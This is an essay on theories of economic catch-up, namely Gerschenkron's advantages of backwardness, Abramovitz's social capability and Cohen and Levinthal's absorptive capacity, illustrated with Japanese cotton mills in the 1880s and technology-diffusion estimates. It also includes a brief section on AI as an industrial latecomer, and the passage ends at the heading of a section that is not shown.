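# Absorptive capacity and the advantages of backwardness as theories of catch-up speed

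## Borrowed technology and the speed of catch-up

Catch-up occurs when a country or firm that starts behind draws closer to the productivity of the leaders. Much of it depends on borrowed technology. A latecomer (a country or firm that begins an industry after others have established it) does not have to reinvent the spinning frame or the blast furnace, because it can buy the machines, read the manuals and hire people who know the trade. This should speed catch-up, and some latecomers have been quick, but Verhoogen (2022), in *Firm-Level Upgrading in Developing Countries*, starts by observing that many firms in poorer countries have been unable to use this advantage. Economists and management scholars have conflicting theories of why some borrowers need years to catch up and others need generations.

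### The same machine in two mills

Suppose two firms buy the same machine, with the same manual, from the same maker. One reaches full output within a year, while the other still has breakdowns and spoiled material five years later. Since the purchases were identical, the difference must come from something the firms did not buy.

In the 1880s the Japanese government wanted a cotton industry, so it bought spinning machinery from one English maker, William Higgins and Sons, and resold it cheaply to mills of about 2,000 spindles each. Masatatsu Ishikawa, the government's technical adviser, and his close associates set up ten of these mills. Seven others took government money but hired their own engineers or got advice from an older private mill in Tokyo. Braguinsky (2015), in *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, compared the two groups using monthly returns from 1883 to 1886. The mills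 under Ishikawa's guidance spun about 25 per cent less yarn per spindle and about 10 per cent less per worker than the other seven.

To combine the two figures, economists use total factor productivity, or TFP: output per combined unit of labour and capital, which serves as a rough measure of technology. In its simplest form

$$\ln Y = \beta_K \ln K + \beta_L \ln L + \ln A$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (here, spindles), $L$ is labour, the two $\beta$s are weights that the researcher estimates from the data, and $A$ is TFP. It is a residual, the part of output that the quantities of machinery and labour do not account for. Braguinsky found it about 16 per cent lower in Ishikawa's mills. Give both kinds of mill the same spindles and the same hands, and his would spin roughly 84 pounds of yarn for every 100 from the others.

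A residual includes the effects of everything the researcher left out, and Verhoogen warns that the usual ways of estimating TFP need strong assumptions that seldom hold in poor countries. In the Japanese case, one omitted factor is the power source. Ishikawa favoured water power, which ran short in some seasons, while most of the other mills used steam. Some of the 16 per cent therefore probably comes from the power source rather than from how well the mills ran their spinning frames, though choosing the wrong power source is also a failure of knowledge. In addition, Ishikawa was not assigned to mills at random.

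His background makes the result less surprising. He had no engineering training and apparently never learned to read English. When he needed to understand an English document on spinning, he had to send it to Nagasaki for translation, which took a year.

The Osaka Spinning Company was more successful. Eiichi Shibusawa, the banker behind it, recruited Takeo Yamanobe, a young Japanese student in London, who switched to engineering and then worked ordinary eight-hour shifts beside the spinners in a Lancashire mill. The machine maker Platt Brothers sent a veteran engineer, William Nield, to guide the installation. Osaka Spinning opened in 1883, soon became the only profitable company in the industry, and had more than 30,000 spindles by 1886. Training and expert help may not fully explain its success, because its machines and scale also differed from those of its rivals. Platt Brothers adapted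 its frames to short Japanese cotton, whereas the rivals' Higgins machines had rollers designed for longer American fibre, and Osaka was about five times the size of a government mill from the start. Comparing the government mills with one another is fairer, and it shows a smaller gap.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in practice

Yamanobe brought home knowledge that a crate of machinery would not have contained. Part of it was codified knowledge, which someone has written down in a form others can read, such as manuals, patents and drawings. The rest was tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and usually gain by practice, such as how a frame sounds shortly before the thread breaks. From here on, know-how means all the knowledge, codified and tacit, needed to run a technology well.

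Verhoogen makes a related distinction in his model of the firm. He defines a technique as a recipe, which consists of a list of inputs and instructions for combining them. A firm's output is then $Y = F_k(M, \lambda)$, where $k$ is the technique, $M$ the physical inputs and $\lambda$ the firm's capability with that technique. Two firms can have the same $k$ and $M$ and still differ in $\lambda$. A firm can hire skilled workers, who count as part of $M$, but it has to acquire capability by investing in it or by learning from its own or others' experience.

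The Japanese mills were short of both kinds of knowledge. *The Role of Cotton Spinning Books*, a history of the industry's technical literature, describes an 1885 meeting at which managers of the struggling mills asked the government to translate English spinning manuals, which it never did. Yamanobe had made his own translations for his trainees, so Osaka had both better books and better teachers, and we cannot determine from its success alone which mattered more. American chemistry provides slightly clearer evidence. After the First World War, US dye makers had full access to German patent descriptions, yet, as Braguinsky recounts from earlier historical work, they could not close the gap until Du Pont hired away top German chemical engineers.

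Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, calculated that in 1910 one cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in Japan, India or China. He attributed the gap to local culture, arguing that differences in technology, management and training did not explain it, and neither did the substitution of cheap labour for machinery. If Clark is right, a latecomer could master the technology completely and still lag in output per worker, and a theory of learning would not explain why.

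The Swedish battery maker Northvolt may be a recent example of weak absorptive capacity, though the facts are in dispute. Founded by former Tesla executives, it struggled to raise production, lost a €2 billion BMW order over quality and filed for bankruptcy protection in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported experts' view that only an experienced Asian manufacturer could fix its technological shortcomings. Some blamed the machinery, which came from the Chinese firm Wuxi Lead. *Absurdity! Blaming Northvolt's Collapse on China* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, replied that Wuxi Lead also equips the successful battery makers CATL, BYD and Samsung SDI. The newspaper was defending a national champion, and a shared supplier does not prove that the machines were identical. If its account is right, though, Northvolt lacked the know-how to use equipment that other firms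 used successfully.

### The frontier and the gap

The technology frontier is the set of the most productive methods in use anywhere at a given time. The technology gap is how far a country's or firm's productivity falls below what those methods achieve. For a Japanese spinner in 1883, the frontier was roughly the methods used in Lancashire.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) turn this into a model that can be estimated. The designs of each technology improve every year, and a country's best machines trail the newest by $D$ years. If designs improve at a rate $\gamma$, the lag multiplies the productivity built into those machines by $e^{-\gamma D}$. At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent a year, a forty-year lag leaves them at about 67 per cent of the frontier, however well people run them. A country with no lag can still be far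 below the frontier if only a few of its firms use the new machines.

### Arrival, use and productivity

"Catch-up speed" can mean three things, which are often confused. The first is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. The second is how widely people then use the technology, which economists call the intensity of use. The third is how fast a country's productivity approaches the leader's. This matters most for living standards, and it depends on the first two, among other things.

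Few countries recorded the date of their first telephone or tractor, so researchers infer the lag from the shape of the growth that followed. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, worked this out for 15 technologies and got an average lag of 45 years. The method treats every country's curve for a given technology as the same curve in a different position:

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

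Here $y_t$ is the log of how much of the technology the country has in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag. A later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down through $\beta_1$. The logarithm makes the curve climb steeply just after the technology arrives and then flatten, so the curvature shows how long ago it arrived.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives the newest estimates, which cover 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years. The estimated intensity of use in developing economies is 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones, or 44 per cent in a regression that also allows for the year of invention. The table gives some of the results, with intensities converted from logarithms.

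| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Adoption lags have fallen almost without interruption, by about 1.2 per cent for each later year of invention in poor countries and 0.7 per cent in rich ones. Intensity of use has not converged in the same way. The internet reached the average country within six years, but developing economies then used it less than half as much as rich ones. These are model estimates, and Fink and colleagues considered the results plausible and precise enough to keep for only 57 per cent of the country–technology pairs.

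The last row needs care because the apparent reversal for technologies invented after 1990 rests only on data for 2G, 3G and 4G. These data count everyone a network covers, including people who cannot afford a phone, so they are closer to a measure of arrival than of use. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN agency for intellectual property, nevertheless interprets them as a sign that the gap in use has begun to narrow.

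The widening gap is compatible with an older finding of convergence. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve a difference in some 17 years. Differences in the use of any one technology shrink as it ages, but through most of the past two centuries each new technology tended to leave poor countries further behind in use than its predecessors had.

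In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world; by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri fed their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use into their model, these alone made the income gap grow by a factor of 2.9, compared with an actual 3.9. Late arrival of technology caused much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while less intensive use caused it in the twentieth. Poor countries therefore fell further behind during a century in which new technology was reaching them faster. Theories of catch-up have to explain why intensity of use diverged, which Comin and Mestieri do not try to do.

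### What governs the speed

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, held that the further behind a country is, the more technology it can borrow and the faster it can grow once growth starts. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied research in firms, held that the pace depends on prior related knowledge, because an organisation can recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge only if it already knows something close to it. They called this ability absorptive capacity. Development economists of the technological capability school held that the skills and organisation needed to run, adapt and improve a technology come mainly from using it in production.

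The Japanese mills cannot be used to test Gerschenkron's idea, because they all faced the same gap with England. Their history fits the other two ideas fairly well but does little to distinguish between them, because Yamanobe had both studied engineering and worked in a mill.

### An AI as a latecomer

An AI model separates these conditions in a way that no country or firm has. Companies train such models on far more manuals, patents and textbooks than any engineer could read in a lifetime, but a model has never run a plant and has no foremen, suppliers or failed products to learn from. In every physical industry, it would start as a latecomer with an exceptionally large supply of codified knowledge and almost no practical experience. Whether it would borrow technology quickly or slowly depends on which theory is right.

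The answer bears on a dispute about whether greater intelligence would soon bring greater physical industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that AI able to do human cognitive work could do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is relatively easy to build. Using US input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The essay's publisher, AI Frontiers, summarizes this scenario as one with "no further breakthroughs required". Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doublings every week at a later stage. In their sequence, AI first directs human workers, and machines that build more of themselves come later.

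An input–output table records purchases, the $M$ in Verhoogen's equation, but not $\lambda$. A growth rate calculated from it applies to plants that already run about as well as American plants do today. The theories of catch-up are about how long a newcomer's plants take to reach that level.

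## Gerschenkron's case that latecomers can grow faster

Gerschenkron gave the most hopeful account of starting late, arguing that latecomers can grow faster. Born in Odessa in 1904, he fled the Bolshevik Revolution, studied in Vienna and joined the Harvard faculty in 1948. He first made the argument in a paper for a 1951 conference in Chicago. The paper was published in 1952 and later opened his book of essays.

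Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, began from Marx's remark that the industrial countries show the less developed ones their own future. He thought this half true. Germany broadly followed England's path, but a latecomer starts when modern industry already exists elsewhere, so it may industrialise at a different speed and with different kinds of firm.

Gerschenkron's main proposition is narrower than the phrase "advantages of backwardness" suggests. He asserted it only for "a number of important historical instances" in which a backward country had finally begun to industrialise, and he did not predict that such countries would begin.

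### Why starting behind might help

A latecomer's most obvious advantage is that it can borrow technology that other countries have already developed. The longer it has gone without adopting new technology, the more it can take over at once. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained this by the age of machinery. If designs improve by 1 per cent a year, and a leading country replaces twenty-year-old machines that were the latest design when it bought them, the new machines will be about 22 per cent more productive. A follower may also replace twenty-year-old machines, but if their design was already forty years old when it bought them, the same new machines will be about 82 per cent more productive than its old ones. Once the follower has the newest machines, its next round of replacement brings it no more than the leader gets, so catch-up of this kind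 should slow as it succeeds.

Gerschenkron thought that latecomers did best in industries where technology was changing quickly. He gave the example of iron, where German blast furnaces overtook English ones. By the early twentieth century, the furnaces of southern Russia, which was even more backward, were better equipped than the German ones. In cotton, by contrast, no country challenged England's lead during the nineteenth century.

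Gerschenkron argued that a poor country with low wages could still have reason to buy labour-saving machines, because people were plentiful but factory workers were not. By factory workers he meant a stable, disciplined group who had cut their ties to the land, and he thought such a group took a long time to form. Labour can therefore be expensive even where wages are low, as Clark's comparison of cotton workers shows. If six people in Asia do the work of one New Englander and each earns a quarter of the New Englander's wage, the labour in a yard of cloth costs 50% more in Asia. On those numbers, the labour-saving machine may well be the better buy, even in a poor country.

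This argument applies better to machine operators than to other workers in the plant. Modern equipment needs fewer operators, but it also needs fitters, foremen and engineers, who were probably even scarcer. Gerschenkron gave much less attention to where they would come from.

Gerschenkron's argument also has a political side, which he summed up in the word "tension", meaning the gap between what a country's economy was doing and what it could do with methods already in use elsewhere. The gap widens while the country stagnates and others advance. For a time, the gains from closing it may not justify the trouble of removing obstacles such as serfdom. Starting small is also hard because industries depend on one another. A steelworks, for example, is of little use without coal, railways and customers for steel. Eventually the potential gains become large enough to force a response, and the country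 then develops many industries at once. Gerschenkron thought this would happen only if the country had usable natural resources and had first removed the great obstacles.

### What changes with greater backwardness

By 1962 he had turned the argument into six propositions, which Lin (2016) quotes in full in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*. In each, he claimed that the more backward a country was, the more likely or more marked some feature of its industrialisation would be.

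Gerschenkron argued that a more backward country is more likely to industrialise in a "great spurt", a sudden start followed by fast growth of manufacturing output. It also puts more stress on large plants and firms, and on producers' goods, which are goods that firms buy, such as steel and machinery, rather than goods that households buy, such as cloth and soap. Only the first of these claims is about speed. The other two follow fairly naturally from borrowing technology, because the best plants were bigger in 1890 than in 1790, and many of the industries with the fastest technical progress sold mainly to other firms.

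The fourth proposition is that the pressure on people's consumption is heavier, because big plants need a great deal of capital early on and people must consume less to provide it. The fifth is that special institutions raise capital for the new industries and give them central, better-informed guidance. These institutions are more coercive and control more of the economy in more backward countries. The last proposition is that agriculture plays a smaller part. Where farm labour is not becoming more productive, farmers cannot provide a growing market for factory goods, so industry has to sell to itself or to the state.

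### Banks in Germany, the state in Russia

Some of Gerschenkron's contemporaries held that industrialisation had prerequisites, among them a stock of private capital built up over generations. England had such a stock, and its early mills were cheap enough that an owner could start small and reinvest the profits. Gerschenkron argued that countries without this capital could find a substitute for it rather than wait until they had accumulated it.

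In Germany, banks were the substitute. By the middle of the nineteenth century, modern industry meant mines, ironworks and railways, which cost far more than a spinning mill. Few German companies could sell shares to the public, partly because most German states were reluctant to permit limited liability before a Prussian law of 1870. Investment banks provided the capital instead. An early one, the Darmstädter Bank of 1853, had help from the French Crédit Mobilier. English banks typically made short-term loans, but German investment banks put long-term money into companies, sat on their supervisory boards and had a say in their decisions. They therefore supplied some of the missing business leadership as well as capital.

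Russia was further behind. Gerschenkron thought banks could not have financed industrialization there because capital was too scarce and standards of honesty in business were too low for people to trust a bank with their savings. The state raised the money through taxes instead. In the 1890s, under the finance minister Sergei Witte, it taxed a mostly peasant population to build railways, and it placed its orders with Russian manufacturers. In the years before the First World War, the state reduced its role and Russian banks began to behave more like German ones. Gerschenkron took that as a sign that the country had become less backward.

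Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, puts at the centre of the theory the idea that backwardness leads countries to substitute for the missing prerequisites in a systematic way. The theory can be proved wrong only because it ties the kind of substitute to the degree of backwardness. Without that link, a historian could pick out some institution in any country that industrialised and call it a substitute. If Russian industry had taken off in the 1890s on private savings alone, that would have counted against the theory.

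### Veblen's earlier version

Gerschenkron credited the point about borrowed technology to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who had made it in a 1915 book on imperial Germany. Veblen was puzzled that Germany had some of the most modern industry in Europe and one of its most old-fashioned states, dynastic and warlike. His explanation was that the Germans had adopted English machine technology ready-made, without the habits and compromises that had grown up around it in England. He called this the merits of borrowing.

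Veblen argued that the English were paying the penalty for having been "thrown into the lead". His best-known example is the railway wagon. British goods wagons were small, and by 1915 it was widely known that larger ones would be cheaper to run. But Britain had built its tracks, sidings and terminals for the small ones.

Old equipment alone does not produce such a penalty. A firm that has paid for its machines can keep using them as long as running them costs less than buying and running new ones, and then scrap them, so owning them cannot leave it worse off than a newcomer who owns nothing. The wagons were a problem because bigger ones were useless until the sidings and terminals changed too, and many of those belonged to somebody else. So the penalty should be heaviest where equipment has to fit together, and quite light in, say, a free-standing mill. This limits how far latecomers can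 count on leapfrogging the leader.

Elhefnawy (2019), in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution, by Thorstein Veblen*, points out that Veblen also did not expect Germany's lead to be permanent, since new equipment eventually becomes old.

### How well the argument holds

Gerschenkron never settled on a measure of backwardness, and he doubted that income per head was adequate. Anyone who wants to test his argument therefore has to decide what backwardness is.

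Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first quantitative test. He ranked France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Russia and Italy by how backward they were relative to England just before their spurts. He left England out of the test because, as the pioneer, it had nobody to borrow from. As a check, he also ranked the six countries by how late they started, which gave nearly the same order. He then examined the first ten and twenty years of each spurt. He could test only four of the six propositions because he lacked data on consumption and plant size.

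He compared rankings with Spearman's coefficient,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of countries and $d$ is the difference between a country's places in the two rankings. It equals 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The later a country started, the larger the share of producers' goods in its manufacturing at the beginning of the spurt. The rank correlation was 0.94, which means that the two rankings of the six countries matched except that two countries in consecutive positions were swapped. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings match at least that closely. Late starters also had less manufacturing output per head at the beginning (−0.89), so lateness was a reasonable stand-in for industrial backwardness.

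The first result fits the third proposition but poses a slight problem for the theory as a whole. These countries' industry was already weighted towards steel and machinery before the spurt began. Barsby remarked that one might call this a prerequisite that the late starters had met better than the early ones. If so, some of their later growth may have come from existing industry rather than from borrowing or special institutions.

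Both coefficients describe starting conditions rather than speed. Denmark's growth fits Gerschenkron's claim about speed, since its manufacturing grew faster after 1870 than that of France or Germany had in their earlier spurts. But it is far from clear that France had a spurt in Gerschenkron's sense, and Barsby kept France in the comparison only because Gerschenkron had used it. Barsby also warned that the measures of backwardness were his own, and that Gerschenkron might have got quite different results. With only six countries, changing the rank of one or two can change the answer.

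A larger difficulty is that all the cases come from Europe before 1914, and nearly all are countries that industrialised. Gerschenkron treated Austria as a failure, but, as Fishlow observes, failure was never central to the theory. In 1967 Gerschenkron himself advised against applying the scheme to the whole world. Fishlow, a former student and on the whole an admirer, adds that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the classes and interests trying to control the state that was supposed to intervene.

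That omission matters for the idea of tension. Acemoglu and Robinson, two economists who study institutions, argued that rulers in Russia, Austria-Hungary and Spain obstructed industry because they expected to lose power if it spread. As a result, these countries were slow to adopt technologies that would have raised their incomes. On this view, a wide gap does not necessarily build pressure for reform and may instead make rulers more afraid of it.

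The record since 1950 is evidence against any simple version of the theory. Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, lists 28 economies whose income per head rose by more than ten percentage points relative to the United States between 1950 and 2008. Only six of them began below a tenth of the American level, though the poorest countries should have dominated the list if distance from the leader were enough. Of those six, only South Korea and oil-rich Equatorial Guinea passed half the American level. About 40 per cent of countries stayed at a tenth or less throughout the period.

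Many of these countries had also tried something close to Gerschenkron's substitutes. After the Second World War, governments across the developing world held down interest rates, directed credit and built large, capital-intensive industries behind trade barriers, measures that Lin compares with those of the most backward European countries. Typically, investment led to a burst of growth, followed by long stagnation and frequent crises. So a country can reproduce the large plants, the producers' goods and the strong state and still not catch up. Lin's figures measure income, which depends on much besides technology, but a pattern this broad is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

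Economic historians have nevertheless kept using the theory. In *Austria-Hungary*, Good reviewed a quarter of a century of research inspired by Gerschenkron and found that much of it was highly critical of the theory, but that no alternative had replaced it.

### Social capability

The usual defence is that backwardness gives a country only the potential for fast growth. On its own, this defence is too easy, because no country's failure to grow fast could count against it. Abramovitz, an economic historian at Stanford, tried to specify what determines whether a country realises that potential.

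Abramovitz began from the observation that countries are seldom behind by accident. Whatever kept a country from using good methods in the past is probably still there, perhaps in a weaker form, when it tries to borrow them. He said such countries lack "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. It covers technical competence, for which he thought years of schooling were a rough proxy, and political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions. He was thinking especially of experience in running large enterprises and raising capital for them. He thought the countries with the most potential were those that are "technologically backward but socially advanced".

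Gerschenkron would have recognised most of this list, but he treated such shortages as something a country could work around with a bank or a ministry. Abramovitz thought they limit what the bank or the ministry can achieve. The limit can ease as countries that take up new technology learn to change their institutions and get better at it with practice. It can also ease abruptly, and here he cites Mancur Olson's argument that defeat in war cleared away vested interests and made room for new people and new firms.

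Abramovitz argues that how fast a country uses its potential in any given period depends on other factors: the channels through which knowledge spreads, how easily workers and capital move between industries, and whether demand and investment hold up.

To see how often backwardness had gone with faster growth, he used data on output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979 and correlated each country's starting rank with its later growth. A coefficient near −1 means that the countries furthest behind grew fastest.

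| Period | Rank correlation between starting level and later growth |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | −0.59 |
| 1913–1938 | −0.70 |
| 1938–1950 | +0.48 |
| 1950–1960 | −0.81 |
| 1960–1973 | −0.90 |
| 1973–1979 | −0.13 |

The advantage of starting behind was very strong for about a quarter of a century after the war, but only moderate before 1914, the period from which Gerschenkron took his cases. Between 1938 and 1950 it reversed. A theory in which the size of the gap alone determines the speed of catch-up cannot explain these swings, whereas Abramovitz can point to war, trade and investment. However, his sample is biased in the theory's favour because all 16 countries had become industrial by the end, which excludes countries that started behind and stayed behind. It also omits Russia, Gerschenkron's main example of extreme backwardness.

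Abramovitz admitted the amendment's obvious weakness, that "no one knows just what [social capability] means or how to measure it". Inferring a country's social capability from its success in catching up would make the explanation circular, so researchers need to measure it separately. *Technology and International Differences in Growth Rates*, a survey of later statistical work, reports fairly consistent evidence that only countries able to mobilise investment, education and research realised the potential for catch-up. This helps somewhat, but investment and research are partly results of growth as well as causes of it. Fagerberg and Srholec (2020), in *Capabilities, Competitiveness, Nations*, treat social capability as a broad definition of a nation's capabilities and technological capability as a narrower one.

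The amended theory predicts that, of two countries with similar social capability, the one further from the frontier can grow faster, and that its growth should slow as the gap closes. This describes a limit on what is possible, but not how long catching up will take. A Russian minister in 1895, for example, could not have used it to estimate how many years a new ironworks would need to reach its promised output.

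To make that estimate, Gerschenkron would have needed to know how a workforce learns, but his account of this omits a good deal. In it, banks and ministries supply money and direction. The Japanese government gave its cotton mills both, and the mills its adviser guided did worse than the rest. In his fifth proposition, Gerschenkron assumes that guidance from the centre will be better informed, without explaining how a banker or an official comes to know more about spinning than the spinners do. He also expected modern machinery to make up for the shortage of disciplined workers, but he did not describe how the workers a plant hires learn to run it, or how long that takes.

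## Cohen and Levinthal's case that prior knowledge limits learning

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, start by asking how people learn to use what they borrow, a question Gerschenkron passed over. While he wrote about backward countries, they studied American companies and wanted to know why some made better use of outside knowledge than others.

A firm can fail at any of the three parts of absorptive capacity: recognising the value of outside knowledge, assimilating it and applying it to commercial ends. It may dismiss a useful discovery, see that the discovery matters but fail to understand it, or understand it but never use it in a product.

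All three depend largely on prior knowledge, which may be as basic as a shared language or as advanced as the latest science in the field. Ishikawa lacked even the shared language and had to send English documents away for translation. Firms often build absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research or manufacturing, though they can also pay for it directly by sending staff for technical training.

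### How one person learns

Cohen and Levinthal start from the psychology of memory. People remember new things by linking them to concepts they already have, so someone with many relevant concepts learns faster. The psychologists Peter Lindsay and Donald Norman used vocabulary to explain this. A word is a label for a structure in memory, and hearing the word often does little for a person who has not yet built that structure. If so, more manuals will help a novice little until they know enough to follow the ones they have.

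Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of students learning the programming language LISP. Those who already knew another language, Pascal, learned it much more effectively than those for whom LISP was the first, partly because they had a better grasp of what the programming concepts meant. (They may also have been keener programmers to begin with.)

Psychologists disagreed about why practice at learning makes later learning easier. One view was that people "learn to learn", acquiring a skill that carries over to new subjects. William Estes suspected that they had accumulated more knowledge and so had less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal did not need to choose, because prior knowledge helps on either view. The difference could matter a good deal to a latecomer, because if Estes was right, its experience in one industry would help it in another only as far as the two have something in common.

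Brief exposure to a subject is not enough to make later learning easier. Harry Harlow, whose experiments were mostly on monkeys, found that little carried over from one kind of problem to the next if practice stopped before the learner had mastered the first. When nobody knows where the next useful idea will come from, a varied background also helps, because someone with varied knowledge is more likely to know something related to that idea.

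Learning is therefore cumulative and easiest close to what a person already knows, so expertise tends to change in small steps. Cohen and Levinthal extended this to the spread of technology, observing that personal computers caught on first among people and firms with experience of larger computers. They also expected an innovation to spread faster when it is fully built into a machine, because its users then need less expertise. The Japanese cotton mills show how rarely that condition holds, since they still had much to learn even after buying spinning frames.

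### How an organisation learns

In a firm, the person who comes across new knowledge is often not the person who can use it. Many firms therefore rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow developments outside and translate them for their colleagues. Yamanobe was a gatekeeper at Osaka Spinning, and his work included literal translation. Gatekeepers are most useful when outside knowledge is far from what the staff already know. But even a very good gatekeeper cannot help colleagues who know too little to follow the translation, so the group as a whole needs some background.

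Relying on a few gatekeepers also works badly when technology changes fast and unpredictably, because no one can tell in advance which department a piece of news concerns. Cohen and Levinthal thought it was better in that case to expose many people to the outside world.

Colleagues need some shared knowledge to communicate, but if they all know the same things, they will struggle to understand outside ideas. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen found that research project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that such groups develop a specialised language that works well internally but makes it hard to take in other people's ideas. They admired the Japanese practice of moving research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years, which gives people both shared knowledge and more varied experience. They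 did not say how much overlap in knowledge is best, and it is hard to see how a manager would measure it.

Cohen and Levinthal also saw a limit to learning by doing. Practice makes a firm better at what it already does but adds little variety to its knowledge, and concentrating on one activity may even narrow what its people know. For example, a mill that has spun cotton for twenty years may be excellent at it but badly prepared for synthetic fibres.

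Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm that lacks absorptive capacity could only partly make up for it by hiring people who have it. To use advanced knowledge, technical staff must also know the firm's own products, procedures and needs, and which colleagues can help with what. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people acquire it only by working at the firm. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study by Denis Lee and Thomas Allen which found that new technical staff took considerable time to become integrated, especially those developing products and processes.

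Du Pont was already a chemical manufacturer with its own laboratories when it successfully recruited German chemists, so the newcomers had colleagues who could understand them. The case looks like a counterexample to Cohen and Levinthal's argument, but it shows only that a firm can buy the missing part of its knowledge when it already has the rest. It is less clear whether a firm with almost none of that knowledge could do the same.

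### Lockout

Cohen and Levinthal concluded from these premises that if a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never get back in, however valuable the field becomes. They called this lockout.

If a maker of electromechanical calculators spends nothing on electronics, the longer it waits, the more it must learn before it can use the latest advances, because each builds on earlier ones. A firm that expected a large enough return would still pay to enter, but this one has nobody who can interpret the early signs that electronics is going to matter. It therefore keeps its low estimate of the field and continues not to invest, while the cost of entering rises.

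The managers in this account don't have to be stupid or stubborn. They make a reasonable decision every year on the information they have, but a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge the value of having more. Cohen and Levinthal thought this could explain some cases in which firms seem to reject ideas just because they came from elsewhere.

Cohen and Levinthal also argued that expertise shapes a firm's ambitions. A firm with little expertise tends to judge itself by its profits and market share, and looks for new methods only when those disappoint. A firm with more expertise, such as Hewlett-Packard or Sony, pursues what the technology has made possible even while business is good. Because looking for new methods builds expertise, both habits tend to last.

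The 1990 paper does not test for lockout, and its examples are suggestive at best. A number of calculator firms left the industry when it went electronic, but they could have failed for other reasons. The political economist Robert Reich worried in 1987 that Monsanto had left a technology for good by giving up one method of making silicon, but this was a fear about the future.

Lockout is nearly the opposite of Gerschenkron's tension. He expected a widening gap to eventually force a country to act because people could see what they were missing, but in lockout they cannot see it. This inability to see the opportunity is probably less of a problem for a latecomer than for a firm at the frontier, because a latecomer can look at finished products and profitable factories. The Japanese in 1883 could easily see that Lancashire was good at spinning cotton, whereas the calculator maker had to judge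 an unproven technology. The rising cost of entry applies to both latecomers and frontier firms.

In 1994 Cohen and Levinthal modelled such investment decisions mathematically in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*. In *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"*, Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg questioned the relevance of the model's starting case, a monopolist, and its treatment of competition and of how firms revise their beliefs. Cohen and Levinthal's *Reply to "Comments on 'Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm'"* defended the monopolist as a way to show how past investment shapes later investment. This is a fair defence of a simplification, but the objection about beliefs is more serious for lockout, which depends on firms failing to revise their beliefs.

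### Research as a way of learning

To test any of this, Cohen and Levinthal needed something they could measure, and they chose spending on research and development (R&D). Economists usually treat R&D as a way of producing new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal argued that it also helps a firm to understand other people's. Their model, which they had published in full a year earlier, comes down to one equation:

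$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the knowledge that firm $i$ gains and $M_i$ is what its own research produces. The brackets contain the outside knowledge available to the firm, which is the share $\theta$ of rivals' findings that leaks out (spillovers) plus $T$, the knowledge from sources outside the industry, such as universities. The firm's absorptive capacity, $\gamma_i$, is the fraction of this outside knowledge that it can use. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the firm's own research.

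Research therefore adds to a firm's knowledge in two ways, directly through $M_i$ and indirectly by raising $\gamma_i$. The size of the indirect effect depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. Suppose the pool holds 100 units and a laboratory would produce 20 units of its own. In an easy field, a firm might use 80 per cent of the pool without a laboratory and 90 per cent with one, so the laboratory adds 30 units in total. In a hard field, the firm might use 10 per cent without a laboratory and 50 per cent with one, so the laboratory adds 60 units. Firms in the hard field therefore have more reason to do research, even though they know less.

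This last step is an assumption about how learning works, and it may not always hold. If a field is difficult enough, a small laboratory might learn almost nothing, and a firm that could afford only a small one would do better to stay out.

Cohen and Levinthal considered a field hard to learn if its knowledge is complex or largely tacit, or if findings build on one another and arrive quickly. They put most weight on whether outsiders had produced the knowledge with the firm's needs in mind. An equipment supplier tells a customer roughly what it needs to know, but a firm that draws on university physics has to work out for itself how the physics is useful.

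In Cohen and Levinthal's model, spillovers also give a firm a reason to do research, because it needs its own to make use of everyone else's. Economists had generally thought that spillovers discourage research, since rivals share the benefit without paying for it. The model also helps explain why companies pay for basic research whose results anyone can read. The work may give them the background knowledge to respond quickly when somebody else makes a breakthrough.

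### The 1990 test

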